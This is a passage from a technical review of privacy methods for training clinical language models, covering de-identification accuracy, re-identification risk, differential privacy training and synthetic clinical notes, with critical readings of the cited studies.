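A hospital can estimate the software's recall on its own notes by having people read some of the output. If reviewers check 300 identifiers and the software has removed them all, they can be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 1%. At SHIELD's average number of identifiers per note, that takes about 40 notes. But SHIELD averages fewer than one patient name per note, so the same assurance about patient names would take about 400 notes.

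Reviewers have to catch the identifiers that the software misses, but they can overlook some too. In Oxford, one clinician working alone found 98.6% of identifiers. In Bordeaux, the models found identifiers that two human experts had missed in nine notes.

The problem was larger in Houston, where the language models removed 414 apparent identifiers that were absent from the human answer key. These were scored as errors, but an expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all 49 to be real identifiers. Most of the identifiers missing from the key were local, such as the hospital's initials, building names and operating room codes. Palacios and colleagues corrected the key for the ten notes with the most disagreement, and Sonnet 4.6's recall on those notes fell from 0.97 to 0.85. When the prompt also named the local kinds of identifier, recall rose to 0.98. That prompt was based on errors in the same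 set of notes, so another hospital should expect a smaller gain until it writes its own prompt.

It therefore makes sense for two people to check the sample and review anything that only a language model flagged. Hospitals should also report recall separately for patients' names. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers in Houston, so a tool could score well overall while missing many names.

### Clinical facts lost by mistake

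Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, studied what de-identification tools wrongly delete. They ran Llama 3.3 and several older tools on 204 Canadian letters referring patients to rheumatologists and on 2,000 discharge summaries from the MIMIC-III database. For three tools on each set, a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 mistaken changes. Some changes altered a drug's name or removed a dose, and one deleted "stop" from "stop smoking".

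In the letters, 89 of Llama's 500 sampled mistakes affected clinical information, and physicians judged that 67 of those could affect diagnosis or treatment. The two older tools had only 22 and 14 such mistakes out of 500. But Llama made 2,404 mistakes in total, while each of the older tools made more than 18,000, many of them harmless, such as removing a clinic's name. Applying the sample rates to these totals suggests that Llama damaged about two clinical details per letter and each of the older tools about four.

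Llama did worse on the discharge summaries, which were longer. The same calculation gives about 13 damaged details per summary for Llama and 4 for the tagger ClinicalBERT. ClinicalBERT's developers had trained it on MIMIC-III, which may have helped it.

Language models can also add details that are not in the original record. In the Oxford study, Google's small Gemma 7B model inserted an injury "sustained one month back" and a follow-up appointment. Kuo and colleagues found no added details in the 50 outputs they read from each of the larger models. A hospital can catch most additions automatically by comparing the two versions of a note and rejecting any change outside the marked identifiers. A tool that only marks identifiers, and leaves the replacement to ordinary software, cannot add a medical history.

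### Does de-identified training text cause hallucination?

No published study appears to have compared how often a model hallucinates when trained on original notes and when trained on de-identified versions. *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (2025) comes closest, training models on notes with surrogates in place of the masks, but it tested them on finding identifiers. The surrogates helped a multilingual model, though poor-quality ones could make results worse. The paper also notes that models trained on MIMIC-III generate the database's masks in their output.

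De-identification may do some harm. If the software deletes "3 mg" from Keller's note but leaves it in her discharge summary, the summary contains a fact the note doesn't support, like those that Hegselmann and colleagues removed from training data to reduce hallucination. Shifting the dates in the note and the summary by different amounts would be worse, because the model would learn to contradict its source.

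The effect could be small. Masking a doctor's name teaches the model nothing false about a patient's treatment, and a careful team could exclude pairs in which the summary contains details missing from the note. To measure the effect, a hospital could fine-tune separate copies of the same model on original, masked and surrogate-filled notes inside its secure data environment, then have clinicians check the summaries without knowing which version produced them.

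### Re-identifying scrubbed notes

Even after every identifier on the Safe Harbor list is removed, notes still contain information about who the patient is. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much remains, using 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone. They removed identifiers with Philter, a widely used rule-based tool, then fine-tuned BERT, an older kind of language model, to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and insurance type, whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note.

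All six predictions beat chance, even with only 1,000 training examples. The model got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time. When predicting the patient's borough, it scored an AUROC of 78%, compared with 50% for guessing and 59% for using a diagnosis alone. It scored 83% on the original notes, so de-identification had removed little of the information about where patients lived.

In the second stage, the researchers looked for patients in a database who matched the predictions and picked one of them at random. The chance of success is:

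> chance of finding the patient = chance that the matching group includes the patient × (1 ÷ number of people in the group)

For example, if the group contains 60 people and includes the right person 20% of the time, the chance of picking that person is about 0.33%. At its best setting, the actual attack had a 0.34% chance of success, about 37 times the 0.0091% from always guessing the most common answers. At that rate, it would identify about 58 of the roughly 17,000 patients in the test set.

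Jiang and colleagues conclude that Safe Harbor is no longer adequate, because its list does not cover what the rest of a note reveals. Their results support this only in part. Safe Harbor never required hospitals to hide a patient's sex or the year of a note. Of the six facts, it would remove only the borough and the month. Philter may also have missed some identifiers. NYU Langone has hospitals in different boroughs, so a leftover building name or abbreviation, of the kind the Houston tools often missed, could help reveal where a patient lived. The diagnosis-only test mostly avoids this problem, and its result was much closer to chance.

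### Inferred facts, named people and access controls

Defenders of de-identification can reply, rightly for most patients, that guessing someone's borough is very different from naming them. The researchers got from six guesses to a name by assuming that the attacker held the hospital's complete patient database and labelled notes to train on. An outsider with a voter list would have names and addresses but not insurance types or the months of hospital visits, and would have to search a much larger population. The researchers' estimate that a 0.34% risk would expose more than 800,000 urban Americans is also unconvincing, because the groups of matching people would grow with the population and the chance of picking the right person would fall.

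The reply is weaker for unusual patients such as Keller, whose neighbour could recognise her without a model or a database. Palacios and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Latanya Sweeney used Washington State hospital discharge data that contained no names or addresses. She matched 35 of 81 people named in news reports to their records. The NYU attack did not use details from news reports and picked at random from each group, so someone with a news archive could have a better chance of identifying some patients than the attack's average suggests.

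A second reply is that hospitals can also keep de-identified notes in a secure data environment and limit who uses them. Kuo and colleagues recommend such controls because redaction is imperfect, and Dorémus and colleagues say pseudonymisation is not enough without them. Jiang and colleagues want access rules to become stricter as the risk of re-identification rises. These controls would make the attack by Jiang and colleagues much harder, since an approved researcher could not bring in a patient database or take the notes out.

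But the controls are optional for notes that meet Safe Harbor, and a hospital may sell or publish those notes. Once the hospital releases a model trained on the notes, the controls also don't protect any details that the software missed or that were never on its list.

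## Training with differential privacy

De-identification removes details that someone has recognised as identifying. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one record can change the trained model, whatever the record contains, so it covers the phrase "retired church organist" as well as Keller's name. This protection can greatly reduce accuracy. In a comparison on hospital discharge summaries, the best model trained with DP scored less than two-thirds as high as the same model trained without it.

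### The guarantee

A training procedure satisfies DP if the following holds for every two data sets that differ in one record, and for every set of possible results:

> P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, which includes random steps, so two runs on the same notes produce different models. D is the data with Keller's note and D′ is the data without it, or vice versa. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would reveal her stomach bleed when asked about her. P is probability, and e is about 2.718. The privacy budget ε limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. δ is a small allowance for cases that exceed this limit, and researchers often set it to 0.00001.

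Suppose that training without Keller's note has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a model that reveals her bleed. The table shows how high that chance could rise with her note in the data, ignoring δ. The last column shows the highest AUROC that any membership test could achieve on average, e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Largest factor (e^ε) | Highest chance of revealing the bleed | Highest membership score |
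|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.011% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.074% | 0.88 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 29.8% | 0.9997 |

These are upper limits, and the real risk may be much lower. But the limit at ε = 8 is so high that a hospital would need other evidence that the model is safe.

*DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains two further properties that are useful in practice. Privacy budgets add up, so if a hospital trains two models on the same notes, one with ε = 2 and one with ε = 3, the total ε is at most 5. The guarantee also holds however people use a finished model, and however many questions they ask it, unless they go back to the original notes.

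Differential privacy does not hide general facts. If thousands of notes show that warfarin can cause bleeding, the model can learn this. Someone who knows that Keller takes warfarin could then guess that she is at risk of bleeding, whether or not her note was in the data.

### How DP-SGD works

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). For each training example, an algorithm calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Ordinary training averages the gradients from a batch of examples and adjusts the weights accordingly. DP-SGD repeats these steps:

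1. Sample a batch, giving each note the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each note.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length, or norm, is greater than a fixed limit C, scale it down to C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random Gaussian noise to every number in the total.
5. Divide by the batch size to get an average.
6. Update the weights.
7. Record how much of the privacy budget the step used, and stop before the total exceeds the limit.

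In symbols, with gᵢ as the gradient for note i, B as the batch size and η as the size of the update:

> clipped gᵢ = gᵢ ÷ max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ ÷ C)
>
> new weights = old weights − η · (1/B) · (sum of clipped gᵢ + noise)

If Keller's gradient has a length of 5 and the clipping threshold C is 1, the algorithm divides her gradient by 5. Clipping limits how much her note can contribute, and the noise is large enough to hide a contribution of that size. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where the developer sets σ. Developers usually choose ε and the number of steps first, then use software to calculate the σ they need. The software uses a more precise method than adding up the privacy loss from each step, which would greatly overstate the total.

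Preference training needs the same protection at each stage that uses patient data. *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) applies DP-SGD in three stages to build a medical chatbot from conversations between doctors and patients. The first stage fine-tunes the model on doctors' replies. The second trains a scoring model to score those replies above ones that a language model wrote in the role of a non-expert. The third uses the scores to adjust the chatbot. The total privacy budget is the sum over the three stages, so ε = 2 for each stage gives ε = 6 overall.

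### Protecting a note or a patient

The "record" in the definition can be a single note or everything a hospital holds about a patient. This choice, called the privacy unit, can matter more than the value of ε. Most software clips the gradient of each training example, which protects one note at a time. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) points out that people who contribute more records get weaker protection under this approach.

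Ronaghi and colleagues used family-practice notes that averaged 14 per patient, and only 3.9% of the patients had a single visit. If a hospital trained on such notes with a note-level ε of 1, the ε for an average patient's whole record could rise to about 14, which would allow including that record to change the probability of a training result by a factor of 1.2 million. The standard conversion also raises δ from 0.00001 to above 1 for a patient with 14 notes. Since no probability can exceed 1, the conversion gives that patient no formal guarantee.

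If copy-forward puts Keller's stomach bleed in thirty notes, a note-level guarantee only limits how much a model trained on all thirty can differ from one trained on twenty-nine. Both models could reveal the bleed without violating the guarantee.

The protected unit can be even smaller than a note. Developers often cut long documents into pieces of 512 tokens and protect each piece separately. Discharge summaries in the MIMIC-III database average about 3,000 tokens, so one summary could become six records.

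To protect all of a patient's notes together, developers can sample patients instead of notes, combine the gradients from each patient's notes, and clip the combined gradient to C, so that a patient with sixty notes has no more influence than a patient with one. Alternatively, they can keep clipping individual notes and calculate the patient-level guarantee afterwards. *Differential Privacy Regularization* (2024) summarises a comparison by Charles and colleagues, who found that sampling whole users tends to work better for the same amount of computing, especially when the privacy requirement is strict.

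Protecting each patient rather than each note lowers accuracy because there are fewer patients than notes. In the family-practice data, a batch of 1,000 notes has a 0.26% chance of including any given note, whereas a batch of 1,000 patients has a 3.7% chance of including any given patient. A higher probability uses up the privacy budget faster, so the developer has to add more noise or train for fewer steps. Reducing the batch to 71 patients brings the probability back to 0.26%, but the same amount of noise is then added to the sum of 71 gradients instead of 1,000, so the noise is larger relative to the sum.

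### Four ways to train a diagnosis coder

In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) compared several ways of using DP on the same clinical task. They trained models to read a MIMIC-III discharge summary and choose which of 50 common ICD-9 diagnosis codes applied. ICD-9 is an international classification that hospitals use for billing and statistics. They trained the models on 44,778 notes from 39,540 hospital admissions and tested them on another 5,586 notes.

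Every method produced a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights and a LoRA adapter:

- Direct training applied DP-SGD to the model itself.
- Distillation first trained two models with 3 billion weights under DP, giving each half the budget. One wrote synthetic notes and the other scored each note for every code. The smaller model then learned to reproduce the scores.
- Synthetic training used DP to train a 3-billion-weight model to write notes, then trained the smaller model on those notes.
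- Ordinary LoRA training used no DP and served as the comparison.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the AUROC of a membership test.

| Method | F1, ε = 2 | F1, ε = 4 | F1, ε = 6 | Membership test | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 | 0.50–0.51 | 5–10 |
| Distillation | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 | 0.49–0.50 | 38–49 |
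| Synthetic training | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 | 0.50–0.51 | 14–15 |
| Ordinary LoRA, no DP | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.57 | 3 |

The best private result, 0.330, was 63% of the non-private score. On average, 4.5 codes were correct for each summary. The best private model got about 11 of the 50 yes-or-no decisions per summary wrong, compared with about 5 for the non-private model. Distillation performed best at the two looser privacy budgets but not at ε = 2, where each of the larger models had a budget of only 1.

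The loss was smaller for some common conditions. For coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, distillation scored 0.67 at ε = 6, compared with 0.78 without DP. Scores generally fell for less common codes. But all 50 codes were common, so the study did not test rare diseases.

The models read only the first 512 tokens of each summary, about 17% of the text, which probably lowered every method's performance. Dufour and Duncan also ran each experiment only once. The size of the gap could therefore change with longer inputs and more careful tuning.

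The membership results are weaker evidence than they look. The test could barely detect training notes even in the model trained without DP, which scored only 0.57. The test also measured protection for notes rather than patients, some of whom had more than one note.

### How much DP protects against stronger attacks

Marek and colleagues ran their stronger membership test, which compares two similarly trained models, at several privacy budgets. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 1 billion weights, on six data sets, none of them medical. Some resembled Pythia's pretraining text, while others, such as German Wikipedia articles, did not. The table gives the average AUROC of the membership test.

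| What they trained | Similar text: no DP | Similar text: ε = 8 | Similar text: ε = 0.1 | Different text: no DP | Different text: ε = 8 | Different text: ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| All weights | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Last layer only | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Added prefix | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

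DP made the attack much less successful, but at ε = 8 the attack still did better than chance with every method. Text similar to Pythia's pretraining data was usually easier to detect, even when the text itself was not in that data. Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1 for sensitive data. That is at least twenty times stricter than the strictest privacy budget in the diagnosis coding study, and even that budget halved accuracy.

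Most of the scores at ε = 0.1 are too high to be explained by leakage alone. A guarantee that strong should limit the average score to about 0.52, yet training all the weights gave 0.75 on similar text. The training and comparison texts may have differed in some other way, or the test or the privacy calculation may have contained an error. The results at ε = 8 are consistent with the theory, so they are better evidence that a loose privacy budget leaves a real risk.

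Researchers also disagree about which weights to train. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA generally gave the best balance of privacy and usefulness. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) found that training all the weights gave the best overall balance, though it recommends LoRA when computing power is limited. A hospital would have to compare both methods on its own notes, and each trial would use some of the privacy budget.

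Fine-tuning with differential privacy (DP) protects only the fine-tuning data. With most methods in the benchmark, nearly all the text that Pythia had memorised in pretraining could still be recovered. If NYU Langone fine-tuned Lang1 with DP, the hospital notes used to pretrain it would remain unprotected.

### Attempts to recover the lost accuracy

DP-SGD normally uses the same clipping limit and noise level throughout training. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) trained a second program to adjust both as training went on. Their method, RLDP, sets a separate clipping limit for each part of a LoRA adapter. They tested it on 101,766 hospital visits by diabetes patients, after turning each row of coded data into a paragraph of standard sentences.

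Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with a score of 1 meaning perfect prediction. At ε = 0.5, RLDP brought GPT-2, a small, older model, to 1.487, compared with 2.138 for the best alternative. For the larger Mistral 7B, the improvement was only from 1.147 to 1.136. RLDP reduced perplexity by an average of 5.4% and matched the alternatives' final results with 71% fewer training steps.

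These sentences followed a template, so they were much easier to predict than real notes. The true ε may also be higher than the stated one, because the controlling program reads the sizes of individual gradients and the loss on each batch before any noise is added, while the budget calculation appears to count only the noisy updates. Most of the membership scores were around 0.35. An attacker could reverse the test's answers and score about 0.65, so scores this far below 0.5 are still informative, although the paper treats them as good protection.

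Sha and colleagues reduced the damage from noise by training fewer layers. Noise affects every weight that training changes, so its total effect grows with the number of those weights. Testing layers on private data would use up the privacy budget, so their method, DP-SelFT, uses a small part of that budget, 0.3 by default, to create synthetic examples and tests the layers on those. It chooses layers that still perform well under the most damaging noise of the expected size.

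The method was also tested with two models on four general language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. RoBERTa-Large averaged 74.5% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 73.5% for the best alternative, and OPT-350M averaged 67.3% at ε = 5, compared with 65.0%. These gains are useful but much smaller than the gap in the diagnosis coding study, and none of the tasks used clinical text.

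### Rewriting the notes themselves

Developers can also apply DP to the notes themselves before training. Software represents each word as a point, with similar words close together, then moves the point by a random amount and replaces the word with one near the new position. "Stomach bleed" might become "stomach ache". A smaller ε means larger random moves.

In *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared two such methods with ordinary de-identification on 102 intensive-care notes from the Netherlands. They then trained models on the altered notes to tell drugs from disorders and to decide whether a drug had caused a disorder or been prescribed to treat it. The second task covers facts like the link between Keller's warfarin and her bleed.

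| Treatment of the notes | F1, drugs and disorders | F1, links between them |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Tagger removes identifiers | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Language model removes identifiers | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| DP rewriting only, best result | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Language model, then DP rewriting, best result | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The best DP results needed an ε of 512 or 1,024, and Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee weakens when ε is above about 10. With ε at 16 or below, the rewritten notes contained fewer than ten usable links between drugs and disorders, too few to train a model. Many settings also produced the same F1 score, 0.1854, which suggests the model had stopped distinguishing drugs from disorders and was giving the same answer every time.

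DP rewriting did not reliably hide identities at the looser settings either. One method left up to 76% of the personal details in the notes. Only having a language model remove identifiers first kept this below 10%, and Miranda and colleagues recommend combining the two. Adding the rewriting would make the notes much less useful for training a clinical model, because it roughly halved the scores that the language model's redaction had preserved. With only 102 notes, small differences between methods mean little, but the differences reported here are large.

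### Rare cases and unsafe advice

DP-SGD makes rare cases harder to learn for two reasons. A model usually predicts unusual notes badly, so their gradients are large and clipping shrinks them the most. The noise is also the same size whether one note or hundreds contain a pattern. Suppose the clipping norm C and the noise multiplier σ are both 1, so the typical noise in any one direction is about 1. A pattern that appears in 200 notes in a batch can add up to 200 to the summed gradient in one direction, while a pattern in a single note can add at most 1, which the noise can easily hide.

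Differential privacy guarantees that Keller's note can hardly change the model, so the model can hardly learn anything that appears only in her note. More data helps only if it includes other patients with the same problem.

Training with differential privacy (DP) could lead a model to give unsafe advice. Suppose three patients in a hospital's records bled after taking warfarin with a particular herbal remedy. A model trained on the notes without DP might learn to warn about the combination, while a model trained with DP might leave the warning out. The danger is greatest for facts found only in local records, which are also the best reason to train on those records. It is smaller for interactions the model has already learned from public text.

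The existing studies do not measure this danger well. Bhujel tested the medical chatbot's safety with automatic checks on 500 prompts. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* reports that one small model's accuracy on clinical knowledge questions fell from 57.4% to 26.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on clinical text, and to 21.5% after fine-tuning with DP. Most of the damage therefore came from fine-tuning. The questions have four possible answers, so both fine-tuned versions scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the difference between them is weak evidence of DP's effect.

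### Hallucination under DP

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured hallucination under DP, but with Wikipedia articles instead of patient notes. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on 20,355 articles, including some on AI and science written after the model's original training. They then asked it to write articles on those subjects and used software to check each claim against the real articles.

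Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about AI topics were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, while fine-tuning with DP resulted in 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. On science topics, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 56.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to about 53.5% with DP at either value of ε. The difference between DP and ordinary fine-tuning was statistically significant in most comparisons, but not for AI topics at ε = 16.

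Human reviewers saw a larger effect. Five graduate students checked claims from 30 articles on AI topics without relying on the software's scores. Among the articles that the software had rated more accurate, the source supported 54% of the claims from the ordinary model and 32% of those from the DP model at ε = 16.

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that DP increases hallucination. The automatic scores support this when DP is compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But DP made little difference compared with the model before fine-tuning, so it did not noticeably damage what the model already knew. Its main effect may have been to prevent the model from learning new facts.

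This is partly because DP spread the model's predictions over more possible words, which made wrong words more likely. The DP model also had to see a fact several times before learning it. With stricter privacy budgets, it failed to learn facts even at the highest number of repetitions tested.

The study also found that DP models often had better perplexity than the ordinary model but got fewer facts right. RLDP's better perplexity is therefore poor evidence that it would reduce hallucination.

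DP might do less harm when a model summarises a patient's record, because the facts are in the prompt and the model does not need to remember them. It might also stop the model from picking up one doctor's habit of adding unsupported statements, though not a habit that many doctors share. A hospital could test this by adding a copy of the model trained with DP to the clinician-checked comparison suggested for de-identified notes.

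### What a privacy budget does not settle

No statute in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom sets an acceptable ε for a model trained on patient notes. An expert assessing a model under HIPAA could use ε as evidence, but would still have to decide whether the risk of identifying a patient was very small. European regulators treat differential privacy (DP) as one piece of evidence that a model is anonymous. Bhujel likewise warns against treating a DP guarantee as proof of legal compliance.

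A hospital that reports a privacy budget should also state δ, the privacy unit, which training stages the budget covers, and whether it includes the trial runs used to choose settings. Retraining on the same patients' records adds to the total ε. If a hospital trains a new model on these records every three months with ε = 2, adding the budgets gives a total of 8 after a year. This is a problem for hospitals that plan to retrain regularly to honour deletion requests.

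The guarantee applies only to what someone can learn about the training notes from the finished model. It does not protect the original notes on the hospital's servers, the copies that people use for testing, or anything about Keller that later enters a prompt or a log.

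## Training on synthetic notes

Once a hospital has trained a model with differential privacy (DP), it can have the model write new notes and train other models on them without using more of the privacy budget. Developers also make synthetic notes from published case reports, or have a language model rewrite real notes. In some tests, models trained on synthetic notes performed almost as well as models trained on real ones, but in the one summarisation test described here they did much worse. Researchers have hardly measured how training on synthetic notes affects hallucination. Some synthetic notes contain details copied from real patients' records.

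### Three ways to write a synthetic note

The methods differ in what they take from real patients. A generator, the model that writes the notes, can work from facts that are already public. Given a published report about a man who bled while taking warfarin, it might write:

> 64M, AF on warfarin 5 mg. Admitted with GI bleed. Warfarin held 6 days, resumed at 4 mg.

Developers can create synthetic notes about invented patients. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that makes up patients, simulates their time in hospital and then writes the notes. Its public data set covers 70 such patients, with 20 to 50 notes each.

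Another method is to give a language model Keller's own note and ask for a similar one. A close rewrite would keep her age, old job, bleed and dose change, so her neighbour could still recognise her. A hospital could instead supply only key phrases, such as "warfarin", "stomach bleed", "3 March" and "10 March". This reveals less, but the generator has to work out what happened, and might write:

> 71-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation. Restarted warfarin 3 March at 3 mg daily after a stomach bleed. Stopped 10 March. No further bleeding. Repeat clotting test in one week.

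The note is fluent and uses the right phrases, but its dates are reversed, so the patient it describes is no longer taking the drug that protects her from a stroke. Such mistakes are plausible, since *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) cites evidence that even models built for long documents struggle with how events unfold over time in clinical text.

The last method is to train a generator on many real notes and sample new ones from it. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) did this with the MIMIC-III hospital records. A generator trained on notes from Keller's hospital would mostly write about common combinations, such as atrial fibrillation and warfarin, but it could also reproduce "retired church organist" from her note. Developers can reduce this risk by training the generator with DP.

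### Asclepius and published case reports

Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly Shareable Clinical Large Language Model Built on Synthetic Clinical Notes*, used GPT-3.5 to turn published case reports into 158,000 discharge summaries. They told it to imitate real notes and to add no clinical details beyond those in the report. GPT-3.5 also wrote a task and an answer for each note. The researchers trained Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on this material and named them Asclepius. They set no privacy budget and ran no leakage test, because the case reports were already public and anonymised.

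The rewriting made the text look much more like hospital notes. A model trained on real discharge summaries had a perplexity of 71.7 on the original case reports and 4.8 on the rewritten versions, compared with 2.2 to 5.2 on real notes. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a note is accurate, so one with Keller's dates reversed could score just as well.

To test usefulness, the researchers trained a second version on 57,000 real MIMIC-III summaries. Four clinicians then scored both 13-billion-parameter models' answers to 100 questions that other clinicians had asked about real summaries. They used a scale from 1 to 4 and gave a 1 to any answer with incorrect or irrelevant content. The model trained on synthetic notes averaged 3.03, and the one trained on real notes averaged 3.15. The difference was not statistically significant, but 100 questions are too few to show that the models are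 equally good.

The model trained on synthetic notes benefited from having nearly three times as many training notes, while the model trained on real notes benefited from being tested on notes from the same hospital as its training notes. Both models learned from answers written by GPT-3.5 rather than by clinicians. Kweon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study hallucination extensively and advise against using Asclepius in patient care.

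Using public sources made the model easier to share. Anyone can download Asclepius, but the version trained on real notes, *Asclepius-R* (2024), is open only to approved users of PhysioNet, the site that distributes MIMIC.

### Rewriting hospital notes with GPT and Mistral

In *Robust Privacy Amidst Innovation with Large Language Models* (2024), Chuang, Sarkar and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B write new versions of 9,817 MIMIC-III discharge summaries. They did not train the generators or use differential privacy. They replaced the masks in the original notes with invented identifiers and counted how many reappeared in the new versions.

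The generators received the whole note, the note without numbers and symbols, or only key phrases. With the numbers removed, part of Keller's note would read "Restarted March at mg daily down from mg", and the generator would have to make up the date and both doses.

When given whole notes, Mistral copied dates into 87% of its versions, locations into 85% and identifying numbers into 10%. When it was given key phrases instead, dates reappeared in 0.02% of versions. Locations still reappeared in 30% because the phrases included place names, which a hospital could remove before using the model. Mistral also copied 64 full names from notes whose numbers had been removed, since that step leaves names in place.

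The researchers then trained software to pick a patient's main diagnosis from a short list, and tested it on real notes. It scored about 0.75 after training on real notes, 0.749 after training on GPT-3.5's versions of the notes without numbers, and about 0.71 after training on the key-phrase versions. The similarity of the first two scores is weak evidence that GPT-3.5's notes are accurate. A note with invented doses still contains the words "atrial fibrillation", so this test cannot detect the errors that would matter most to a doctor treating Keller.

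### Term2Note

Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, applied DP to full-length discharge summaries. Their system, Term2Note, works in four steps:

1. Software splits a real summary into up to six sections and picks out the medical terms in each.
2. It converts the terms into numbers and adds noise, and a model turns the result into a new list of terms.
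3. A generator with 1 billion weights writes each section from the new terms. The researchers trained it with DP on 122,202 summaries from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital as MIMIC-III.
4. The system produces four versions and keeps the one that another model, a later version of Asclepius, finds most predictable.

The noise can change the terms so much that they describe a completely different patient. In one example, the real terms included "laparoscopic" and "incisions", while the noisy list included "chronic low back pain" and "referred to cardiac surgery".

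The researchers trained a model on the synthetic notes to assign real patients to about 20 broad diagnosis groups. The table shows the results when the terms and the generator have the same ε. The last two columns weight rare and common groups equally.

| Training notes | F1, all decisions | F1, average of groups | AUROC, average of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Synthetic, no DP | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
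| Synthetic, ε = 8 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Synthetic, ε = 5 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Synthetic, ε = 2 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Wu, Schlegel and colleagues say that models trained on synthetic notes performed comparably to those trained on real notes, and the first column partly supports this. But the AUROC column shows that, within the average group, the models trained on synthetic notes were no better than chance at telling which patients had the diagnosis. Their F1 scores may mostly reflect learning which groups are common. Even the model trained on real notes did poorly, probably because the experiment used only 204 notes, which is also too few for the differences between privacy budgets to mean much.

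A larger experiment is closer to what Keller's hospital wants. The researchers trained a model to write the part of a discharge summary that describes the hospital stay, using more than 36,000 real notes or synthetic versions of them. They scored its output with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the doctors' text. The model scored 27.3 after training on real notes, 13.1 with synthetic notes made without DP, and 15.7 with synthetic notes at ε = 8. Most of the loss therefore came from making the notes synthetic rather than from DP. The gaps were smaller on some other similarity measures, but none of them measured whether the summaries were true.

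Two physicians each checked 20 synthetic notes for clinical problems, and one found none in 45% of the notes. The problems they found included conflicting medicines and a note that misidentified omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, as an antibiotic.

To test for leakage, the researchers inserted five passages containing personal details into the training data, repeating each 100 times. Three of the five reappeared in the synthetic notes without DP, and none did with DP at ε = 8.

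The stated privacy budget applies to each note, not each patient. It also holds only if the terms come from different notes than those used to train the generator. If a hospital used the same notes for both steps, with ε = 5 for each, the total ε could reach 10. The researchers also treated MIMIC-III as public data when training the model that produces the term lists, so the guarantee does not cover the patients in that dataset. Published case reports gave similar results, so a hospital could avoid this problem by using them instead.

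### Identifiers that reappear despite DP

Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, tested whether differential privacy stops identifiers from reappearing in synthetic notes. They fine-tuned LoRA adapters for three generators on 1,304 notes from i2b2-2014, a collection built for testing de-identification software. Realistic substitutes replace the real identifiers in these notes. They then prompted each generator to write a new note from a real note's key phrases, with known identifiers removed. The table shows how many of the 1,304 notes had an identifier reappear in their synthetic version, averaged over three runs with the shorter prompts.

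| Generator | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13 | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 20 | 28 | 49 |

DP clearly helped with GPT-2 but made almost no difference with Llama 3.1. The guarantee may still have held, because DP does not forbid any particular word and does not cover the prompt, which came directly from the patient's note. In one case the prompt contained "continues to work at Alaska" and the generator produced "Alaska Airlines". The real note had "Alaska Air", but a model could guess the airline without having seen the note.

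The researchers reported no comparison with notes left out of training, so the counts do not distinguish memorisation from guessing. The prompts were the larger source of leaks. When the researchers left identifiers in the key phrases, the two Llama models leaked them for 257 to 323 notes.

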